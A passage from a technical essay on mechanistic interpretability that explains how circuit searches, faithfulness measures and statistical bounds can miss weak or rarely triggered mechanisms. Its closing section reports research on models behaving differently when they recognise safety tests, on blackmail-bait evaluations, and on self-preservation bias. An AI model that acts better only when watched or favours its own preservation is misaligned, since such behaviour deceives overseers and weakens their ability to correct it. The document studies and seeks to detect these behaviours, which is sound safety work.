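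Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only the lists of edges could conclude that the models copy rare and common words differently.

In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three samples from the same band. Yet a circuit extracted from one sample was about as accurate on another sample as on its own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Of the edges that appeared in only one condition, just 1 to 2 percent recurred in all three samples.

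Bayat Makou and colleagues also built circuits from shared edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. This suggests that the models have several routes for the same information, and that the search keeps different routes in different samples. An edge that appears in only some circuits may therefore be a useful alternative route rather than noise.

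The tests can detect a large difference in mechanism. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. Using the same procedure, they found that the circuits for copying and recall differed in both structure and behaviour.

It is much less clear that the tests would detect a weak mechanism. They had an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy also can't reveal the weak mechanism in the running example, because that mechanism never changes the answer. The study shows that circuits with quite different edges can carry out the same main computation, but two such circuits could still include different weak mechanisms.

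Repeating the search is useful in either case. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. For weak mechanisms, it would be better to also list the edges that appear in, say, 10 to 50 percent of runs and patch them in groups, since some may be alternative routes that form an OR gate.

### Removing edges one at a time

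The circuits in the copying study came from ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It doesn't average a fixed set of scores. It starts with the whole graph and works through the edges, replacing the activation that each one carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this barely changes the output, the replacement becomes permanent. For a current circuit $C$, ACDC removes edge $e$ if

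$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{C \setminus e}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_C) < \tau$$

where $P$ is the full model's output, $P_C$ is the circuit's output and $\tau$ is the threshold. Every decision takes the earlier removals into account, so ACDC will usually keep one side of an OR gate.

The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. For Pythia-410M, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a control condition to choose a threshold of 0.00025. In that condition, ACDC removed about 77,000 of the model's 80,581 edges, and the final divergence was 0.29, more than 1,000 times the threshold. The average removal added only about 0.000004. The loss of a mechanism spread over many edges could easily account for part of that 0.29.

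In the running example, a heuristic adds 4.0 and a second mechanism adds 0.2. Removing the second mechanism from the full model gives a divergence of 0.00031. If a single edge carried the mechanism, this would be only slightly more than ACDC needs to keep it at a threshold of 0.00025. If ten edges carried 0.02 each, no removal would add more than 0.00006 to the divergence, so ACDC would delete all ten.

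The order of removal can matter more than the threshold. Suppose earlier removals have lowered the logit difference from 4.2 to 3.2. Removing the second mechanism now adds 0.0057 to the divergence, 18 times as much as before, so ACDC easily keeps it. But if the earlier removals included an opposing component, the logit difference might have risen to 5.2. Removing the second mechanism then brings the output closer to the original, so the divergence falls and ACDC deletes the mechanism at any positive threshold. A researcher can check for this by running the search in several orders.

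The threshold has no natural value. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values and selected one for each model by weighing circuit size against divergence. Moving to the next value up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three but hardly affected how well they transferred between frequency bands. A small threshold is better for finding weak mechanisms, but it leaves many more edges to interpret.

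### The faithfulness ratio

After selecting a circuit, researchers usually check how much of the behaviour it reproduces when they replace everything outside it. Elimadi uses a common form of this measure:

$$F = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})}$$

Here $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. A ratio of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and a ratio of 1 means it matches the full model. Elimadi treats a set of edges as a faithful circuit only if the ratio is at least 0.85.

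Suppose that a behaviour depends on four mechanisms whose contributions add up, with shares of 80, 12, 5 and 3 percent. Several circuits would meet the 85 percent standard:

| Mechanisms in the circuit | Ratio | What the circuit omits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 12% | 92% | 5% and 3% |
| 80%, 5% and 3% | 88% | 12% |
| 80% and 5% | 85% | 12% and 3% |

A search that adds the strongest mechanisms first would stop after two and miss the third. If all contributions are positive, only mechanisms whose share is larger than the gap between the threshold and 100 percent are guaranteed to be included. With a threshold of 85 percent, those are the mechanisms with a share above 15 percent. To guarantee that the 5 percent mechanism is included, the threshold has to be above 95 percent.

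Raising the threshold that far can make the circuit much larger. Elimadi's GPT-2 small model with ordinary further training needed 1,000 edges to reach 85 percent on IOI, but 16,000 (about half the graph) to reach 95 percent. A version trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs also needed 1,000 edges for 85 percent, but only 2,000 for 95 percent. At 70 percent, the ordinary model had the smaller circuit, with 512 edges against 1,000, so the threshold can determine which of two models seems simpler.

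When a circuit of half the graph is too large to interpret, the researcher can keep the 85 percent circuit and rank groups of the other edges by how much of the remaining gap each group closes. The 5 percent mechanism accounts for 5 of the 8 points missing from a 92 percent circuit, or 62.5 percent of the gap.

### Ratios above 100 percent

The guarantee fails if the model has opposing components. Suppose the helpful mechanisms add 5.0 to the logit difference, an opposing component subtracts 1.0, and the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0. The full model's logit difference is 4.0. A circuit that includes all the helpful mechanisms but omits the opposing component has a ratio of 5.0 / 4.0, or 125 percent.

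A researcher who sees a ratio of 125 percent at least knows that something is missing. If the circuit also omits helpful mechanisms worth 1.0, the ratio is exactly 100 percent, which hides the absence of both the opposing component and a fifth of the helpful contribution. Averaging over inputs can hide errors in the same way, since ratios of 120 percent on half the inputs and 80 percent on the other half average 100 percent.

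A score based on KL divergence doesn't reward a circuit for exceeding the original output. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges, uses

$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{D_{\mathrm{KL,cut}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the circuit's divergence from the full model and $D_{\mathrm{KL,cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge removed. Any difference from the original output lowers the score. However, this score is far less sensitive to small omissions. In the running example, a circuit without the second mechanism has a ratio of 95.2 percent by logit difference but a KL score of 99.95 percent. An apparently excellent KL score is therefore compatible with the complete absence of a mechanism that has a 4.8 percent share.

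Khadka also shows why the same target can't suit every behaviour. The agent chooses from the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, so its score can't exceed what those edges achieve together. Their combined KL score was 0.93 to 0.99 for variants of IOI but only 0.85 to 0.92 for a task about completing code documentation. Khadka therefore sets each target slightly below the maximum for that behaviour. This makes the search feasible, but meeting such a target gives no information about mechanisms outside the 3,000 edges.

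The result also depends on what the researcher counts as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges the search rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions in the copying study, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A weak mechanism could run through the rejected edges and contribute to the score without appearing in the published circuit.

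### How much loss can remain unexplained

Researchers who study general text often report the fraction of loss recovered, with the loss of a badly damaged model as the zero point. This baseline can make poor explanations look good. For example, the separately trained transcoders raised the loss of Bushnaq and colleagues' model from 2.71 to as much as 3.70. If the zero point is 10.8, the loss of a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, then even at 3.70 the model recovers 88 percent of the loss. Losing one weak mechanism, which raises the loss by 0.0033, would leave the figure at 99.96 percent.

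Converting the lost performance into training compute gives a better sense of scale, as with the GPT-4 autoencoder that reduced the model to the level of one trained with a tenth of its compute. If the loss above some irreducible floor $L_0$ falls in proportion to compute raised to the power $-\alpha$, the effective compute that remains is

$$\frac{C_{\text{effective}}}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_0}{L_{\text{explanation}} - L_0}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

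If we assume $\alpha$ is 0.15, a 10 percent rise in the reducible loss is equivalent to losing nearly half the training compute. An explanation that seems nearly complete could therefore be missing much of what the model learned late in training.

The conversion depends on a scaling curve that researchers may not have for the model, and it makes little sense for a narrow task such as IOI. It also still uses an average. If the reducible loss is 1.0, a mechanism whose removal adds 4.0 to the loss on one token in 1,000, where nothing else helps, counts for about half a percent of the compute. A mechanism that responds only to a hidden trigger counts for nothing if the trigger never occurs in the test data.

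People have disagreed for some time about what standard is realistic. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, called 99 percent a reasonable everyday standard and said that some cases might need many more nines. Rohin Shah replied that explanations don't recover 99 percent of the loss while remaining meaningfully sparse, even for parts of a model's behaviour. Elimadi needed 16,000 edges for 95 percent, which suggests that this was still a problem in 2026. A circuit that met the 99 percent standard could still omit the second mechanism in the running example, which accounts for only 0.5 percent of the reduction in loss.

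Not all unexplained loss is worth explaining. A language model memorises many passages, and memorising each one lowers the loss slightly. An explanation that recovered everything would have to include all of them. One way to set them aside is to damage the model slightly, for example by adding noise to its weights until the loss reaches a chosen level, and then check whether a proposed mechanism is still there. This should work for robust, widely used mechanisms, but a weak mechanism might disappear along with the memorised passages, so its absence from the damaged model would not be evidence against it.

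It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular addition improves the explanation than to set a single acceptable level of unexplained loss. Causal scrubbing provides a way to do this. As described by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the researcher first writes down a hypothesis in three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping from the simpler graph to the model's components. The hypothesis then determines which activations the researcher can swap:

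- If a component supposedly computes only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for an input containing 5 can be replaced with its activation for one containing 8.
- If a component supposedly doesn't matter, its activation can come from any input.

The researcher makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows and compares the loss with the original model's. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same. Chan and colleagues warn that passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis correct, but a large rise in loss shows that the hypothesis leaves something out.

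For a weak mechanism, the researcher can compare two hypotheses that differ only in how they treat it. Under the first, the mechanism is unimportant, so the researcher replaces its activation with one from a random input. Under the second, it carries specific information, so the replacement comes only from inputs with the same information. In the running example, suppose that a random replacement favours the right and wrong answers equally often. The first hypothesis then raises the loss by about 0.0036, while a correct second hypothesis leaves it unchanged. The gap between their logit differences is easier to detect, averaging 0.2. Using the same inputs and the same random swaps elsewhere for both hypotheses prevents errors in the rest of the explanation from adding noise to the comparison, although those errors can still change the size of the gap.

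## Testing a candidate and reporting what may have been missed

An explanation may fit better once it includes a proposed weak mechanism, but the improvement could come from a quirk of the inputs, damage caused by the replacement value, or a component that slightly affects many behaviours. Lee and colleagues describe three common failures in causal claims about models. An intervention may change several behaviours, it may work on one input but not on similar ones, and several features may all seem to control the same behaviour. They argue that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. For a weak mechanism, a researcher can write down numerical predictions of its effects before testing.

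### Four tests for a candidate

In the running example, where the proposed mechanism adds 0.2 beside a heuristic worth 4.0, the claim makes four predictions:

| Test | Predicted result | Error it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mechanism on new inputs | Logit difference falls from 4.2 to 4.0 | The effect was a quirk of the inputs in the search |
| Double its output | Logit difference rises to 4.4 | The removal only damaged the model |
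| Measure unrelated behaviours | Changes well below 0.2 | The component affects everything a little |
| Do the same to matched components | Few have an effect of 0.2 | Any component of that size and depth would do |

New inputs should differ in more than wording. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. If the researcher claims that the mechanism matters only on certain inputs, the new sample should also include inputs where removing it should have no effect. When removing the mechanism, the researcher should again hold any known backups at their ordinary activations.

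*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) measures how often suppressing a direction in the activations stops a model from using a tool it would have used, and how often adding the direction makes the model use a tool it otherwise would not have. The test used 100 examples per benchmark that were not used to find the direction. For a weak mechanism, the change in log odds is a better measure than the number of changed decisions.

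Strengthening a component can also mislead, because at twice its normal output it may influence a behaviour that it never influences in an ordinary run. Smaller increases reduce this risk. Raising the output by 10 percent should add 0.02 to the logit difference, which is easy to measure because a forward pass is repeatable.

For the fourth test, matched components could be others in the same layer whose activations change by about as much between the two prompts. One or two such controls are not enough, because random interventions sometimes work. *Angular Steering* (2025), which controls refusals by rotating activations within a plane, tested replacing one of the plane's two directions with a random one. Steering became worse in most models but still had a clear effect in Llama-3.2-3B. The candidate therefore has to outperform a distribution of controls, as the name movers did against matched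 trios of heads in the study of backups.

### Why searches for small effects find false ones

Suppose 32,000 edges have no average effect, but each one's effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 inputs, the standard error of each average is 0.05. The largest of the 32,000 averages will typically be about 0.21, which looks just like the weak mechanism in the running example. No edge would reach 4.0 by chance, so this problem hardly affects a search for strong effects.

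Real weak mechanisms are probably also rare among the candidates. If 20 of the 32,000 edges have a real effect, a test that detects 80 percent of real effects with an error rate of 1 percent will find 16 real ones and about 320 false ones. The strict error rate from the previous section removes nearly all the false ones but requires more inputs.

Selection also inflates the estimates of real effects. An edge with a true effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.05 can pass a cut-off of 0.20 only if its estimate is at least twice the true effect. The reported estimate should therefore come from new inputs.

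Almost every component changes the output a little, and with enough inputs each of these changes becomes statistically significant. No statistical correction solves this, because the effects are real but uninformative. The researcher needs to know how large an effect the same procedure would find where no relevant mechanism exists.

### Comparisons with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, as many studies did at the time.

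The paper reports similar results for neural networks with random weights. In an untrained copy of BERT, an early language model, some combinations of activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction removes these correlations. The harder cases are results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a randomised network.

To find such cases, the researchers trained probes on real models and on 100 randomised versions of each:

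| Information | Model | Result against randomised versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer was distinguishable, though all beat guessing by a wide margin |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers were better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers were clearly better |

For the randomised versions in the geographical test, the researchers kept Pythia's learned token encodings and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the encodings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and a probe on the last randomised layer still explained about 38 percent. Information already in the input can therefore survive layers that compute nothing useful, giving the false impression that those layers learned it. Only the trained model's advantage over the randomised one is evidence of something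 the layers learned.

The proposed remedy is to run the complete analysis on $B$ randomised networks and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the real model and $T_b$ is the result for randomised network $b$. If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 networks it can fall to 0.0099. The same formula works for matched components. If 3 of 100 have an effect at least as large as the candidate's, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or 0.04.

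Repeating the complete search in each comparison reduces the number of randomised networks needed. Testing 32,000 edges separately at an error rate of 1.6 in a million would take about 640,000 randomised networks. If the researcher instead records only the largest effect found in each network, 20 or 100 networks are enough, because the largest effect already reflects the number of edges.

A fully randomised network is a poor comparison when testing a weak mechanism. It has no strong heuristic, and its logits may be on a different scale, so an effect of 0.2 could be unusual there for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. The paper lists other options, including partially trained checkpoints, shuffled labels, and randomising only one block, and notes that each can be used to answer a different question. Randomising a single block would preserve most of the model's ordinary behaviour.

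Shuffling the labels takes less compute. The researcher swaps the right and wrong answers on a random half of the prompts and repeats the search, but first has to exclude the known strong components. A heuristic with an effect of 4.0 could easily average 0.4 in either direction when its sign is shuffled over 100 prompts, which would hide an effect of 0.2.

Beating a randomised network doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The paper's example is an OR gate with two nodes, A and B, that both copy the input. A circuit containing A, B or both reproduces the output perfectly, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. Switching on A when the input is 0 raises the output to 1, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Switching on B rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. The strengthening test can therefore confirm a redundant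 mechanism that the removal test misses.

### An upper bound on missed effects

A search can also end with no candidate. To make such a result informative, the researcher has to state how large an effect could have escaped. Kramár and colleagues provide a way to calculate this as a final check on AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores, which exact patching can check. In their tests these were the top 1,024.
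2. Pick a prompt pair at random and form a random group, including each component with probability $p$.
3. Patch the whole group at once and record the change in the output.
4. Repeat this many times with new groups and new prompt pairs.
5. For each component, subtract the average change in groups without it from the average change in groups with it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
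6. Find the smallest effect size that the data rule out for every component not set aside, at the chosen level of confidence.

For step 6, they test a possible effect size $\theta$ by calculating

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_{+} - \bar{i}_{-}|}{\sqrt{s_{+}^2/n_{+} + s_{-}^2/n_{-}}}$$

where $\bar{i}$, $s$ and $n$ are the average change, its standard deviation and the number of groups, with the component (+) and without it (−). A large $t$ means that an effect of size $\theta$ would be hard to reconcile with the data.

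Suppose the researcher patches 10,000 groups, including each component in a group with probability 0.1, and the resulting changes have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of each difference is 0.033. Among 10,000 components with no effect, the largest difference would typically be about 0.13 by chance. Adding 1.645 standard errors to that difference gives a bound of 0.19 at 95 percent confidence, just low enough to rule out a missed effect of 0.2.

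Patching each of the 10,000 components exactly would take 10,000 forward passes for one prompt pair and a million for 100 pairs, whereas each random group can use a new pair. The bound grows slowly with the number of components. With 2.7 billion components, it would rise only to about 0.27 if the standard deviation stayed the same. Halving a bound takes four times as many groups.

Kramár and colleagues applied the procedure to two cases. In one, the largest component that AtP\* had missed turned up fairly early. In the other, AtP\* had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling as they added data.

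The method assumes that patching a group changes the output by the sum of its members' separate effects. If components also interact in pairs, Kramár and colleagues show that a component's estimate is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions. Backups create such interactions. In the earlier example, removing the mechanism has an effect of 0.2 with its backup in place and 2.0 without it. If the backup is in one group out of ten, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.38, which matches neither the effect of removal (0.2) nor the full contribution (2.0).

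More complete redundancy is a bigger problem. If a mechanism that contributes 2.0 has two perfect backups, removing it changes the output only in groups that contain both backups, and only one group in 100 does. The estimate is 0.02, so a bound of 0.19 is compatible with a mechanism that contributes 2.0. Larger groups would contain both backups more often, but removing them would also disturb more of the model and increase the errors from other interactions. The bound therefore applies to the effect of removing a component from a mostly intact model, which can be much smaller than the component's contribution.

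### A bound on how often a mechanism acts

Even when a mechanism's average effect is bounded, it can have a large effect on rare inputs, such as adding 4.0 on one input in 1,000. To bound how often it has a sizable effect, the researcher can examine random inputs one at a time and count those on which the effect is at least, say, 0.5.

If a mechanism acts on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the chance that it acts on none of $n$ random inputs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

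$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if none of 3,000 random inputs contains an active case, then fewer than about 0.1 percent of inputs contain one, with 95 percent confidence.

At the 0.1 percent limit, a service that handles 10 million requests a day could still have 10,000 active cases a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires 3 million inputs. The limit also rises if the researcher misses active cases, doubling to 0.2 percent if the method detects only half of them. It applies only to the source of the sample, so a sample of ordinary text cannot rule out a hidden trigger that never occurs in such text.

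Researchers whose search finds nothing should therefore report both limits, along with the prompts, output measure and replacement value used to obtain them. For example, they might report that no unexamined component had an average removal effect above 0.19, and that the suspected pathway's effect did not exceed 0.5 on any of 3,000 random inputs.

### Formal guarantees

Mathematical verification can sometimes cover every input in a continuous range, which sampling cannot do. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits whose output provably stays within a tolerance of the full model's for every input in a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. They join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input, and verification software calculates a guaranteed limit on how much the two outputs can differ.

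They compared these circuits with ones that had passed the same test only on sampled inputs:

| Images | Sampled circuits that stay within tolerance everywhere | Average size, sampled and certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
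| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (airport runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

The search by sampling took less than a second in every case. Certified circuits are only slightly larger on average, so a circuit that works on the samples may need only a few more units to work throughout the region. Some of those units could belong to weak mechanisms, but the comparison doesn't test this.

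The tolerance determines what a certified circuit can omit. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit can't leave out anything whose absence would change the output by 0.2 anywhere in the region, unless another omission offsets it. For a mechanism that acts rarely, this is a much stronger guarantee than an average. But it covers only the chosen region, and the mechanism's trigger could easily be outside it.

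Hadad and colleagues worked with small vision networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends formal checks to transformers, but only for specific claims about a circuit over a declared set of inputs, such as the claim that the circuit always makes the same decision as a short program. Its methods are not intended to verify arbitrary language models, and one of them installs such a program as the circuit's attention mechanism, so the researcher verifies a modified model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes current proof and verification methods as limited to small models.

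Faster software may not remove every limit on certification. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves that certifying a function from examples can be hard for a simplified class of transformers with slightly more capacity than the function needs. For a large language model in 2026, the realistic option is therefore a statistical bound on a stated set of prompts.

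### Networks with a known mechanism

The best way to learn what a search misses is to run it on a network whose mechanisms are already known. The Tracr compiler translates short programs into transformer weights, so each component has a known function. InterpBench instead trains transformers to follow a specified circuit, which gives them more natural weights. The MIB benchmark also includes a model trained this way. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes benchmarks with known circuits as the clearest source of correct answers for methods that locate circuits.

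Researchers can also train a language model to have a hidden trigger or objective. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to output a marker when it classifies a prompt as part of an evaluation. The researchers then know which behaviour they planted in a realistic model, but not which components produce it.

A single benchmark score can be high even if a method misses every weak component, because the strong ones are easier to rank correctly. A benchmark for weak mechanisms should vary the planted mechanism's share while keeping the total fixed. With a total of 4.0, it could include these cases:

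| Share | Weak on every input: planted mechanism adds | Strong on few inputs: planted mechanism adds 4.0 on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1 input in 2 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 input in 10 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1 input in 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 1 input in 1,000 |

A heuristic would supply the rest of the 4.0. In a compiled network, the researcher can set each share exactly by scaling the planted component's output weights. Trained networks are more realistic but may not have the intended share, so the researcher would have to measure it afterwards by intervening on the planted mechanism.

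The benchmark also needs control networks that contain the heuristic but no planted mechanism. Each method's detection threshold would be set so that the method flags something in at most 5 percent of the controls, and its score would be the percentage of planted mechanisms it finds at that threshold. A detection should count only if the method identifies the right components. Without the controls, a method could score well at the 0.1 percent level by flagging every effect of 0.004.

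With 100 networks in each cell of the table, a detection rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The results should also state how many inputs each method used. If a mechanism acts on one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has only a 63 percent chance of including any input on which it acts, however good the method's scores are. Further versions of the test could add a backup or an opposing component to the planted mechanism, since these may hide it even at a share of 50 percent.

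### Suppressing representations of being tested

Developers have already used interventions to look for a hidden influence in models they release. A model may behave better when it recognises that a scenario is a safety test, which would make it look safer in tests than it is in ordinary use. In experiments for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers suppressed internal representations related to this recognition.

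*Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when it read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Suppressing these representations considerably reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and in some cases also increased misaligned behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

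If a model's misaligned behaviour increases after researchers suppress its evaluation awareness, that awareness may have been restraining it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the suppressed direction may also overlap with one that directly controls refusals, in which case the model would behave worse even if awareness had no influence. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations just by observing that awareness and behaviour change together. They could repeat the intervention with the refusal direction removed from it, and could also suppress random directions of the same size for comparison.

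*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study, measured how often models favoured their own preservation. It also steered an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, to suppress or strengthen its awareness. Suppressing awareness left the self-preservation rate nearly unchanged. Strengthening awareness lowered the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, while the share of answers with words indicating awareness rose from 0.8 to 5.2 percent.

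The model rarely mentioned being in a test even before the intervention, which may explain why suppressing and strengthening awareness seem to give conflicting results. If awareness was equally rare internally, suppression had almost nothing to remove, so the unchanged rate of self-preservation is weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter. The result of strengthening awareness is also ambiguous, because self-preservation fell by 16.8 percentage points while mentions of awareness rose by only 4.4. Either much of the added awareness went unmentioned, or the intervention affected self-preservation directly.

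An unchanged result can also mean that the intervention was too weak. In the model that outputs a marker, stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset, while adding vectors to the activations reduced it less. Someone who tried only the vectors would have underestimated how much the behaviour depends on the model's judgement about whether it is being tested. It is therefore worth checking how much an intervention reduces this awareness before drawing conclusions from its effect on behaviour.

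Models that often mention being in a test are better candidates for suppression. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 42.6 percent of cases in the self-preservation study and had a self-preservation rate of 12.7 percent. This low rate could reflect the model's ordinary behaviour or a response to the test, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell which without steering the model.
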